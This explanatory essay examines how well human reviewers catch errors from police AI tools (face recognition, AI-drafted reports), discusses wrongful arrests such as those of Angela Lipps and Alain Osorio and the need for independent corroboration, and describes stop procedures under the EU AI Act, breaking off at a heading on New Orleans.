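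People switched mostly because they were unsure of their own answers. When the system was right, they changed to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed and on 6.7% of those where they had felt definite. When it was wrong, the figures were 33% and 6.7%. Confident participants were right more often than hesitant ones, so they had some reason to keep their answers, but even the most confident first answers were right only 74% of the time. This resembles selective rejection, though people have few beliefs to defend in a lab task with strangers' faces.

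Time pressure made people switch more often. It did not significantly increase the number of system errors they accepted, but the study included only two errors at each speed, too few to tell whether it does.

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which participants missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs of faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. If the same holds for police reviewers, better software will make them worse at catching the errors that remain. The paper's own participants, all Londoners, worked with a system that made no mistakes on the test pairs. Although they knew it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar pairs, none of them matched its perfect score.

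These experiments are all limited because participants had only two photographs as evidence and nobody would be arrested if they were wrong. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or more afraid to overrule the machine.

### What police records can show

Unlike researchers, police forces rarely know which outputs were correct. Officers who act on a false alert usually discover the error as soon as the person shows identification, but if they dismiss a correct alert, the wanted person leaves and nobody learns of the mistake. A force can therefore estimate how many wrong outputs its officers reject, but seldom how many correct ones.

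Officers stopped no one after four of the ten false alerts that the BBC counted in London, so they appear to have rejected 40% of the errors. With so few cases, the true share could easily be 15% or 70%, and officers may have lost some of the four people in the crowd.

Older evidence from London suggests that officers accepted wrong matches too readily. In July 2019, Fussey and Murray published the first independent review of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials, for a University of Essex project on human rights and technology. According to Computer Weekly, they observed a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to approach people the system had flagged, including some who did not match the watchlist.

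American records on face searches suggest something similar. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* describes an investigation by three journalists, who found 23 police departments with detailed enough records to examine. Fifteen of those departments had arrested people identified by software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. The figure doesn't show how many such arrests each department made, but it does show that the practice was not confined to a few departments.

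For other tools, it is unclear which outputs were wrong. If officers visit someone with a high risk score and nothing happens, either the score was wrong or the visit worked. With gunshot detectors, an officer who finds no cartridge case cannot tell whether the reviewer mistook a firework for a gun or the gunman used a revolver, which does not eject its cases. A reviewer who labels every doubtful sound as gunfire will miss few shootings but will often send armed police to fireworks. Some errors may also be impossible to reject. In a force that lets officers raise a score but never lower it, officers will correct none of the scores that are too high, however good their judgment.

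*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 investigators at a British law enforcement agency. The investigators wanted a tool that justified its results, gave a confidence score and indicated when it was uncertain, and they put accuracy ahead of speed. They also expected people to validate its output and to check input that might be hard for the software to interpret. These preferences are sensible and come from people who know the work, but they are not evidence that a confidence score would help investigators catch errors.

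### Reports that AI drafts

Unlike someone checking a match, a reviewer checking a drafted report has to find the error before rejecting it. Axon's Draft One, for example, uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a narrative, with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in. It does not process the video.

*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, describes tests at Carnegie Mellon University. In one, researchers told the software that an assault victim had not gone to hospital, without giving a reason, and the draft stated that the victim had refused to go. An officer skimming for nonsense will miss this kind of error because it reads naturally. The memo also mentions an error in Utah that was presumably easier to catch, where a film playing in the background led to a draft stating that an officer had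 turned into a frog.

In a second exercise, the Carnegie Mellon team gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. None of them had training in editing AI text, and the memo doesn't report how many officers took part or what share of the errors they missed. The result is a warning, but it can't be used to estimate how often officers miss such errors.

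A false draft may also change what the reviewer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 participants an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it a day later. The same team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, reports that errors in such a report can distort memory of the incident, and that two safeguards, including active review, gave only partial protection. This is worse than ordinary automation bias, because an officer whose memory has shifted towards the draft can no longer rely on that memory to check it.

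Supervisors may not know which reports need closer attention. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) describes a study in which 92 senior officers tried to tell AI-assisted reports from others and did no better than chance. The study did not test whether they could find mistakes, and an AI-assisted report could go unrecognised because it was good.

Measuring how well officers edit requires the software's first draft. If an auditor compares a signed report with the video and finds no errors, the draft may have had no errors, or the officer may have removed them. If the auditor does find an error, it may have come from the software or from the officer. Without the draft, nobody can count its errors or calculate what share of them the officer rejected.

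EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) concluded in July 2025 that the use of Draft One, Axon's AI report-writing tool, could not be meaningfully audited, and blamed Axon's design choices. Some departments cannot identify which reports began as AI drafts, because officers paste the text into the official form, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. California now requires agencies to keep the AI's first draft and a record of later changes. These records make it possible to measure how often officers correct the AI's errors, but someone has to watch the video to tell whether a changed sentence is a correction, a matter of style or a new mistake. The police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit of this kind.

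Checking also takes time, which vendors promise to save. Some vendors claim that AI cuts report-writing time by 80% to 90%, but according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, the most rigorous study so far found no saving. A department that bought the software to free up its officers has little reason to ask them to replay the recording.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest proposal is to hide the software's score, and the best support for it comes from a fingerprint experiment. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes how researchers shuffled the software's list of candidate prints before examiners saw it. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Removing the scores and shuffling the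 list would prevent reviewers from seeing which candidate the software ranked highest.

For faces, the evidence is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a robber's picture and three innocent lookalikes with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, assigned at random. A higher score made a face look more similar to the robber's but did not affect whom participants accused, as they chose the three men almost equally often. Most failed a later check on what they had read, so they may have largely overlooked the scores. More alarmingly, 110 of the 149, about 74%, accused one of the three men, although "none of them" was an option and the correct answer. Hiding the scores would not have prevented this, because the list itself suggested that the robber was on it.

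Hiding only the score can backfire. Mueller and colleagues found that participants were equally accurate whether they saw the similarity score or just "match" or "mismatch", but seeing only the verdict pushed them towards "match" and made them overconfident on difficult pairs. With the score, a reviewer can at least see when a result fell only just above or below the threshold. It seems best to remove both score and rank from candidate lists, but to show the score where the reviewer will see a verdict anyway, as the officer in the control van does with a live alert.

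*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, like many others, recommends that reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the system's output. Hua and colleagues' participants did this, but still abandoned about 40% of their correct first answers when the system was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the system's answer first, so judging first may still have helped. A better reason to judge first is that it puts the reviewer's own answer on record. A force could then forbid action unless the reviewer had answered "same" before seeing the software's result. Hua and colleagues also cite research in which combining separate human and machine judgments by formula worked better than either alone. People seem to lose this advantage when they combine the judgments themselves.

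*Seeded errors* are known mistakes that a supervisor adds to a reviewer's work to test whether the reviewer catches them. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists for the same purpose. Seeding lets a force measure how many errors reviewers catch, which police records can't show because they don't identify which outputs were wrong. If a team catches 70 of 100 seeded errors, its true rate is probably between about 61% and 79%, which is precise enough to distinguish Team A from Team B. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert, though this is inferred from the experiments on rarity. The planted errors must resemble real ones. Axon already sells a product that injects errors into drafts, but the Federation of American Scientists memo notes that they are unlike the errors AI tends to make. Planted live alerts must stay on the reviewer's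 screen, because officers might respond to one even after it was cancelled and endanger an innocent person. At Kenwood High School, cancelling a real alert failed to stop a police response.

Experiments support having a second reviewer work separately from the first. Howard and colleagues' labels had the same effect when volunteers believed a human had supplied them. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants leaned towards the supposed decision of a super-recogniser, a person with exceptional ability to recognise faces, and being good with faces themselves did not protect them. Even two people who work separately may make the same mistakes. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that humans tend to go wrong on the same pairs of faces as the software, so a second reviewer will be least reliable on the matches the software is most likely to get wrong.

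Choosing better reviewers by testing staff before giving them the job may be a force's cheapest remedy. The passport staff in White and colleagues' study scored from 20% to 85%, and other research finds that such differences persist across tests. The force would still need seeding to find out whether reviewers who test well also perform well in live operations.

Audits should check the outputs that reviewers accept as well as those they override. The errors that reach the public are all among the accepted outputs, so an audit of overrides alone will miss them.

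### What a reviewer is still good for

Riehle (2026) reports in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* that the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency found that organisations often rely heavily on human oversight to limit the risks of AI. The agency warned that this oversight may fail if people trust the output too much or miss its errors. The experiments support the warning. In some of them, the software alone outscored the human and software together, which suggests that the human made the results worse.

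That conclusion depends on how often the software is wrong. Let *W* be the number of wrong alerts and *R* the number of right ones, and let the costs be those of stopping an innocent person and of missing a wanted one. Review does more good than harm when

*W* × *d* × cost of a wrongful stop > *R* × *m* × cost of a missed person.

In Hua and colleagues' experiment, right outputs outnumbered wrong ones by 12 to 1, so even occasional wrongful rejections outnumbered the errors caught. A live camera can produce more false alerts than correct ones. In the imaginary crowd of 100,000 described earlier, a threshold of 50 produced about 53 false alerts and 9 correct ones. Reviewers who performed like Hua and colleagues' participants (*d* of 27%, *m* of 17%) would spare about 14 innocent people a stop and let one or two wanted people go. At a threshold of 60, they would spare about one innocent person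 and still let about one or two wanted people go. Applying laboratory rates to street policing is crude, but the comparison shows that a weak reviewer can be well worth having when a system produces many false alerts, and nearly useless when its threshold is strict.

Police reviewers can also use evidence that the experiments left out. Stewart and Kukucka ran a second task in which they attached a random biographical detail to each candidate. Participants most often accused the candidate with convictions for similar crimes. Another candidate had supposedly been in prison at the time of the robbery. Both details can bias the person comparing faces, so a force should keep them from that person. But if real records show that a candidate was in prison at the time, an investigator can reject the match on that alibi without being skilled at comparing faces.

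## Why a face match needs independent evidence

A prison record can clear a candidate because it does not depend on how he looks. Evidence against him should not depend on his looks either. *Corroboration* is evidence for an identification that does not come from the AI output, such as a record that the suspect's bank card was used near the scene of the crime. Written policies at many American police forces require it before officers arrest anyone whom a face search has suggested. For example, the model policy of the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a face search does not by itself establish *probable cause*, the level of evidence that the US Constitution requires for an arrest or a search warrant.

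### An override made in advance

Under the corroboration rule, police cannot act against a person identified by a face match until someone finds other evidence against them, so a tired or credulous reviewer who does nothing causes no harm. The EU's two-person check has a similar default, but both people may be comparing the same two photographs. Bank records and phone locations provide evidence that does not depend on those photographs.

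A face match needs independent evidence because the software's top candidate can be the wrong person more often than not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the offender's picture is in the database, and that when it is, the software ranks him first 80% of the time. The top candidate is then the offender in 40% of searches (0.5 × 0.8). In the other 60%, the top candidate is a stranger who looks like him.

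A high score from face recognition software does not establish that the person it matched is the one police are looking for. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after a search rated him a 93% match for a man he had never met, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026). A similarity score measures how alike two pictures are, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that they show the same person. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that two civil liberties groups made this point in a brief in the Killinger case.

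A detective usually can't estimate the chance that a face match is correct, because he seldom knows how likely the offender is to be in the database. If the offender isn't in it, every candidate is innocent. American courts have never set a percentage for probable cause, so someone could argue that a 40% chance is enough, but the detective doesn't know that the chance is 40%. If independent evidence is always required, he doesn't need to make that estimate.

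One way to judge whether evidence corroborates a face match is to ask whether it would still point to the candidate if nobody had run the search. A detective's impression that the faces look alike fails this test, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance. An arrest record adds little if the database consists of arrest photographs, because every candidate will have been arrested.

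### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and forged documents to take money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. A face search produced the name of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, and Detective Lucas Heck of the Fargo police came to suspect her.

News reports differ on who ran the face recognition search. Fargo's police had no face recognition software. Their chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said that police in West Fargo, a separate city, had run pictures from the suspects' fake identity cards through their own system while investigating a similar case. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) gives his account, along with West Fargo's statement that it shared the result at Fargo's request. The software came from Clearview AI, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts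 lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) wrongly attributes the identification to a "face recognition camera".

Lipps's lawsuit alleges that Heck received results from both a West Fargo analyst and the state's intelligence centre, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (Carmenaty, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Zibolski's account that the police should have used the state database from the beginning and that he sent it the surveillance photographs only in March 2026. West Fargo's role is therefore well established, but the state centre's role in 2025 is an allegation.

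Which picture was searched matters more than who ran the search. A forger can put anyone's face on an identity card, so even a perfect match would have identified only the person in the photograph, who may not be the person at the bank counter. If there is an even chance that the card shows its user, the 40% in the earlier example falls to 20%. Zibolski said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance pictures too.

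Fargo police sent the case to the county prosecutor on 2 June. About four weeks later the prosecutor charged Lipps with eight felonies and a judge issued a nationwide warrant. A US Marshals task force arrested her on 14 July, at gunpoint by her account, while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She spent more than three months in jail in Tennessee, then about eight weeks in North Dakota, where she could not pay bail of $100,000. Part of the Tennessee detention also concerned unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

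The evidence that freed her was ordinary bank records, which placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. On 12 December her lawyer told the prosecutor about material that might clear her. A detective and the prosecutor interviewed her on 19 December, 158 days after her arrest, and dropped the case within five days. The police timeline printed by Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, lists no earlier interview. Zibolski said his department did not know she was in custody until 5 December. Checking her alibi took less than two weeks once somebody looked at it, and the police could have done it in June.

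Lipps says she left jail with four cents and no winter coat, and lost her home, her car and her belongings while she was away. The dismissal did not fully clear her, as the police and prosecutor concluded only that her involvement was "not definitive". In March 2026 Zibolski apologised for the effect on public trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still active. He also said that the police had arrested someone else over the frauds.

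West Fargo's detectives had the same match but charged nobody over the incident in their own city because, their force said, they lacked the evidence. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, the complaint claims that a West Fargo investigator considered Lipps as a suspect and declined to seek a warrant. West Fargo allowed only specially trained officers to use the software and forbade arrests based solely on a match, whereas Fargo had no policy. This is only a loose natural experiment on the corroboration rule, since the two forces were investigating different incidents and West Fargo's case may have been weaker in other ways.

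### What Fargo admits and denies

Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in federal court in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises their answer.

| Point | Lipps's complaint | The city's and Heck's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | Heck had nothing to corroborate the match | Investigators used the match alongside other methods |
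| How Heck described the match | He presented it as an identification and did not disclose that it was only a lead | Denied |
| Contrary facts | He knew that she lived in Tennessee and did not resemble the woman on video | Denied |
| Policy and training | Fargo had no policy, training or supervision for face searches | It had no written policy and no in-house training, but its supervision was adequate |
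| Fault | Heck and the city are liable | Any fault lies with Lipps or with others outside the city's control |

The two sides agree only that there was no policy and no in-house training. Zibolski's public admission of "investigative errors" is of limited help to Lipps, because a careless investigation can still be lawful. The defendants also claim several kinds of immunity and have asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently. Electric 94.9 reported the request in early December 2026 and mentioned no ruling.

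Before he apologised, Zibolski had defended the arrest by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had each reviewed the case and found probable cause. But a judge deciding on a warrant normally knows only what the police and prosecutor present. If Heck left out what the complaint alleges he left out, the two later reviews added almost nothing to his own.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on a similar arrest. The fullest account is on the legal news site Diario Judicial. At that stage of the case, the judge had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing.

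On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier refused because they thought his Texas driving licence was fake. The cameras had a clear view of his face. Kilmer, of the Florence police, later ran a still through face recognition software, which linked it to a police mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer decided that the profile was also Osorio's, for reasons that do not appear in the case file.

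According to the complaint, Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed. Kilmer nevertheless swore that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools", compared it with the video and concluded that the men matched. He didn't mention face recognition. A court issued a warrant, and police in Florida arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case for good in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

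The whole time, Florence police policy treated a face match as a lead that could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the written claims before either side gathers evidence. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused, holding that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures, does not let a detective leave the assessment of probable cause to AI. He said an arrest cannot rest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

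The warrant was the main obstacle for Osorio, because a warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest. It does not defeat the claim if the officer obtained it with statements that he knew were false or misleading, or that he made with reckless disregard for the truth, and if the rest of the sworn statement would not amount to probable cause. In this case, apart from the "investigative tools" and the supposed resemblance, the sworn statement described the crime but not who had committed it. Kilmer relied on an earlier appeal ruling that an officer does not make an unlawful arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith found that case different because nobody in it had accused the officer of misleading a judge and the information had come from an FBI file.

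Kilmer also claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that no court had yet declared it unconstitutional to rely on face recognition alone. Judge Meredith replied that earlier cases already barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and from obtaining arrests with recklessly false statements, and that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem even without those cases. Meredith imagined a detective who consults a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each person he passes in the street and asks for a warrant as soon as the answer is yes. The judge allowed that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought that trusting it without question is not very different in principle from trusting the toy that way.

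The comparison undervalues the software, which does narrow the search, but it is a fair description of a detective who did no work of his own. Later evidence may show that Kilmer did more than the complaint alleges, and the judge said he could then receive immunity. The ruling comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind the judge in North Dakota.

The decision is also limited because Kilmer allegedly both relied on the match alone and concealed it. It gives less guidance on a detective who tells the judge that he has only a face match and gets the warrant anyway, or on one who adds a little weak corroboration. Fargo's defendants say they had other evidence, so the reasoning in Osorio's case will help Lipps only if she can show that this evidence was weak.

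### Why a line-up built around the match is weak evidence

The obvious way to corroborate a match is to show a witness a line-up that includes the candidate's photograph. The police did this in Dillon's case. In November 2023 a man had tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and a search on the security footage returned Dillon, who lived 300 miles away in Fort Myers. A restaurant employee picked him out of a line-up, and the police used the match and the employee's identification to get a warrant.

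Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Dillon's side says that the employee had described the offender as a regular customer, and that Dillon had told an officer about the long scar on his face. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents him, alleges that the warrant application left out both details, the poor quality of the picture, and a number-plate search that found no sign of his vehicles in the area. The court has not yet tested these claims.

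The employee need not have been careless. A line-up is informative when the police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his looks, such as fingerprints or a tip, because an innocent suspect would then resemble the offender only by chance. But a face search goes through a vast number of strangers to find one who looks like the offender. Even an innocent suspect found this way will resemble the offender, so a witness who picks him out confirms only the resemblance.

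The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a pick is worth. It is the chance that the witness picks the suspect if he is guilty, divided by the chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the line-up by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(pick | guilty) / P(pick | innocent).

Suppose a witness picks the real offender with probability 0.8 and an innocent person with ordinary looks with probability 0.1. A pick is then 8 times as likely if the suspect is the offender as if he is innocent, which is strong evidence. If the innocent person is a look-alike whom the witness would pick with probability 0.6, that ratio falls to about 1.3. Say the software's top candidate has a 40% chance of being the offender, or odds of 2 to 3. At a ratio of 8, a pick raises his chance to 84%, but at 1.3 it raises it only to 47%. A detective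 who treats a pick of a look-alike as ordinary evidence will wrongly think he has a strong case.

More witnesses are not much help. Even if seven witnesses picked the candidate, and their errors were independent, their picks together would count for slightly less than one ordinary pick (1.33⁷ is about 7.5). This kind of line-up is better at clearing people than at incriminating them, because a witness who does not pick the candidate is more informative than one who does. Witnesses fail to pick the real offender 20% of the time and the look-alike 40% of the time, so a failure to pick the candidate halves the odds of guilt and lowers the probability from 40% to 25%.

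All of these probabilities are invented, and 0.6 may be too pessimistic. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, only about a quarter of participants accused any one of the look-alikes. They were comparing photographs, not remembering a crime, but the result suggests that filling the rest of the line-up with people who resemble the offender just as closely would partly solve the problem, because wrong picks would spread across the line-up. If witnesses picked a look-alike 25% of the time and the real offender still 80% of the time, the ratio would be 3.2. But the real offender would also be harder to spot, and if witnesses picked him only half the time, the ratio would be 2.

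The ACLU has challenged such identifications in court on a different ground. In the Woodruff case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive, meaning it steers the witness towards the suspect. In a New Jersey case, the ACLU (2024) added that such an identification cannot support probable cause. Better procedure, such as using an officer who doesn't know which picture is the suspect's, can reduce suggestion, but it doesn't address the resemblance.

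Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance avoids the problem. Such evidence was available in all three cases and pointed away from the candidate: Lipps's bank records, Osorio's job in Nebraska and the plate-reader search for Dillon's vehicles.

### Four ways to enforce the rule

A *written policy* is the quickest to adopt. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) took effect on 25 March, the day after Zibolski's apology. It treats a match only as an investigative lead, which officers may not use as the sole basis for an arrest or for identifying someone to establish probable cause. Officers should submit every available picture of the suspect, which addresses the fake-card mistake. They must also record which agency ran the search, how many leads it produced and what else supports the identification. The policy bars officers from using other forces' software,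 so Fargo will no longer accept results from West Fargo, which looked at the match and charged nobody.

Florence had a policy, but Osorio still went to jail, which shows how little a policy can achieve alone. The policy mattered mainly afterwards, when the judge found that it had warned Kilmer against relying on the software alone. The journalists' investigation described earlier shows that other officers also acted on a match.

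Policies often forbid officers from relying "solely" on a face match, which is a weak safeguard. An officer can satisfy that rule by adding a look-alike line-up, even though he learns almost nothing from it. Fargo's policy is somewhat better because it also calls for "independent" steps and evidence, but it doesn't define the word. Its examples include bank records and phone data, which are independent of the match. They also include open social media accounts, which may be independent if they show where someone was, but not if they only supply more pictures of the same face.

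Fargo also requires a supervisor's sign-off, both before a search and before the case goes to a prosecutor. Zibolski said that under the new process a supervisor could suggest other steps first, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). That might well have saved Lipps, since one request for her bank records would have been enough. But in Reno the supervisor told the officer to arrest Killinger. A sergeant works for the same force as the detective, usually reads the same file and may want the same arrest. The sign-off is worth more if the supervisor has to name the independent evidence, not just approve the case.

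*Disclosure to the judge* involves someone outside the police who can refuse the warrant. Fargo's policy requires officers to document a face search in their reports, but does not expressly require them to mention it when they apply for a warrant. Police in Cleveland, Ohio, did not mention a face search when they applied to search the home of a man named Tolbert. The detective's sworn statement said only that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office where agencies share intelligence. The face search had returned several people, with a warning that the result was only a lead, according to *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' outline of a brief from it and others supporting the defence. Police found evidence in the home, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and prosecutors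 appealed, the ACLU of Ohio reports.

Excluding the evidence punishes concealment, but it may let a guilty suspect go free. Honest disclosure at the start does far less harm, because if the judge refuses the warrant, the detective can look for more evidence and apply again.

A useful disclosure would cover which picture the police searched, its quality, how many candidates came back, and any searches that found nothing. *Surveillance of NYCHA Residents, Facial Recognition False Arrest, Karen Read Trial Evidence*, from the Legal Aid Society newsletter digitalforensicslas, describes a New York case in which the police unit that normally runs face searches found no match in a video and the Intelligence Bureau then found one. The first unit's officers do not have to record how they reached a negative result, so a judge might never learn of that result.

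Fan (2025) proposes rules for notifying defendants before trial so that they can challenge such identifications. This notice comes too late to prevent an arrest, but it could shorten the time that someone like Lipps spends in jail. Telling the judge about the face match before they sign the warrant can prevent the arrest, provided that the judge understands what the match means. A judge who takes a 93% match to mean 93% certainty may sign more readily than if they had not been told about the software.

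A *statutory ban* on arrest from a match alone would cover forces that have no policy, like Fargo in 2025, and a police chief could not waive it. ID Tech reports that a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants. A statute can also set a penalty for breaking the rule, which policies tend not to do. But a ban that uses "alone" has the same loophole as a policy that uses "solely", and nobody can enforce it if warrant applications mention only "investigative tools". Of the four measures, compulsory disclosure to the judge, which naturally belongs in a statute, would probably help people like Osorio the most, because the other three work only if somebody finds out that the police ran a search.

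### The police reply

Police chiefs tend to blame these arrests on bad detective work. Zibolski called Lipps's case "a big training issue". In Detroit, a former chief testified that a detective who had relied almost entirely on a match had done "clearly sloppy" work, according to ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed in a lawsuit over another wrongful arrest. On this view, the software works as it should because it gives investigators a name to check when they have no other leads. It can also help to identify trafficking victims and the dead, and a wrong match is less likely to lead to an arrest in those cases.

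Much of this is right. West Fargo police received the same match as Fargo police but did not jail anyone because of it. Each of these arrests also depended on an officer skipping a check that was not difficult or expensive.

Misuse and the tool can both explain the mistake, though. Without a face search, even a careless detective in Fargo would have had no reason to suspect a woman in Tennessee. The software also makes officers more likely to carelessly treat resemblance as confirmation, because the innocent people it suggests look like the offender to detectives and witnesses. If officers in several states make the same mistake with the same kind of tool, their employers should expect it and plan for it.

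Police who give this reply must also accept the corroboration rule. If a match is only a lead, requiring other evidence before an arrest takes away nothing that the software was supposed to provide. Under the rule, some guilty people will stay free for longer or for good because detectives find nothing to support a correct match. That is a serious loss when the crime is violent. But the police can still question the candidate, check his alibi and keep looking. If they find nothing, they cannot tell a guilty candidate from an innocent one who looks like him.

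## How people stop a police AI system

Requiring independent evidence limits the harm one wrong match can do, but the software keeps producing matches. If someone has loaded the wrong watchlist, or the police learn that they had no legal power to scan faces, officers would have to reject every alert separately and would probably miss some. Stopping the system, or at least that use of it, is safer, but an order to stop does not always work. In several American cities, number-plate cameras stayed on, or reappeared on their poles, weeks after officials ordered them off.

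### Four levels of stopping

| What stops | Who would normally order it | How fast it acts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search or deployment | The investigator, or the officer in charge of the cameras that day | Seconds to minutes | Every other search and camera |
| One function, such as live alerts | A senior officer, through whoever controls the settings | Minutes if the force controls the setting, otherwise whenever the supplier acts | Cameras, storage and searches of old footage |
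| The whole system in one force | The chief officer, a regulator or a court | Hours to days | Installed equipment, stored data and other forces' systems |
| The supplier's access and collection | Whoever signed the contract, often a city government, or a court | Days to weeks, because of notice periods and the removal of equipment | Copies of the data that other agencies or the supplier already hold |

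The times are approximate, and who holds each power varies from place to place. A bigger stop does not automatically include the smaller ones. For example, a city can cancel its contract while a patrol is still looking for someone because of an alert from the day before.

### The stop button and the safe state

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene in it, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a *safe state*. This duty, like the Act's others on high-risk police tools, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

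The Act does not define a safe state. A workable definition is a condition in which the halted system can do no further harm. A circular saw is in a safe state once its blade stops turning. A police system can still cause harm after it stops, through information it has already sent out or because people were relying on it, so the safe state depends on the type of system.

Live cameras with face recognition are stopped only when they send no alerts and retain no data. If only the alerts are turned off, the software still compares faces and may store the results, which someone can look up later. Even with face recognition off, the cameras may still record ordinary video, and the police can run a face search on it afterwards.

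When a force stops using a risk-scoring system, the fallback is a manual assessment. Leaving the score blank is unsafe because a busy officer may read it as "low risk", and a victim of domestic abuse may then get no visit. The old scores also remain in the file after the software stops, and the force should mark them as suspended so that nobody relies on them.

A police drone needs a controlled landing when someone stops it, because cutting the power over a crowd would be worse than almost any software error. A drone above a motorway should fly elsewhere before landing. If the fault is in the software that follows a suspect, the pilot can switch off that software and fly by hand.

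Report-drafting software is the easiest case. The officer types the report, as officers did until recently, and treats any unfinished draft as unchecked.

A "similar procedure" might include phoning the supplier and asking it to switch the system off. That would be a generous reading, because the overseer could not interrupt the system if nobody answered the call.

### When the law requires a stop

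Under Article 26(5) of the Act, a police force must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when officers follow the instructions. It must also, without undue delay, inform the supplier and the authority that supervises such products. The force does not need proof. But the Act's definition of risk comes from product safety law and covers only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The force also makes the first judgement about its own system.

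INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) offers some help with that judgement. It scores a harm by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 15 or more is "extreme" and calls for urgent action, including redesigning or discontinuing the system. A force that considers wrongful arrests possible (3) and severe (4) gets 12, which falls in the band below. That band calls for immediate attention and strong mitigation but not for discontinuing the system, so a force could complete the questionnaire honestly, expect some wrongful arrests and keep the system on.

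Under Article 5(3), police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use of live face recognition in public. In an urgent case they may start without it, if they apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. This rule already applies, but it matters only in countries whose law permits such use.

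Article 26(10) sets a similar rule for face searches on recorded images when the police are looking for a particular suspect or convicted person. They have up to 48 hours to apply for authorisation, and if refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. But the rule exempts a search that first identifies a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The search that produced Angela Lipps's name was of roughly this kind, so the police might not have needed authorisation even in Europe.

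Both provisions let police use the system for a day or two before an independent authority refuses permission. If police arrest someone during that time, deleting the data does not release them.

### New Orleans: turning off the alerts

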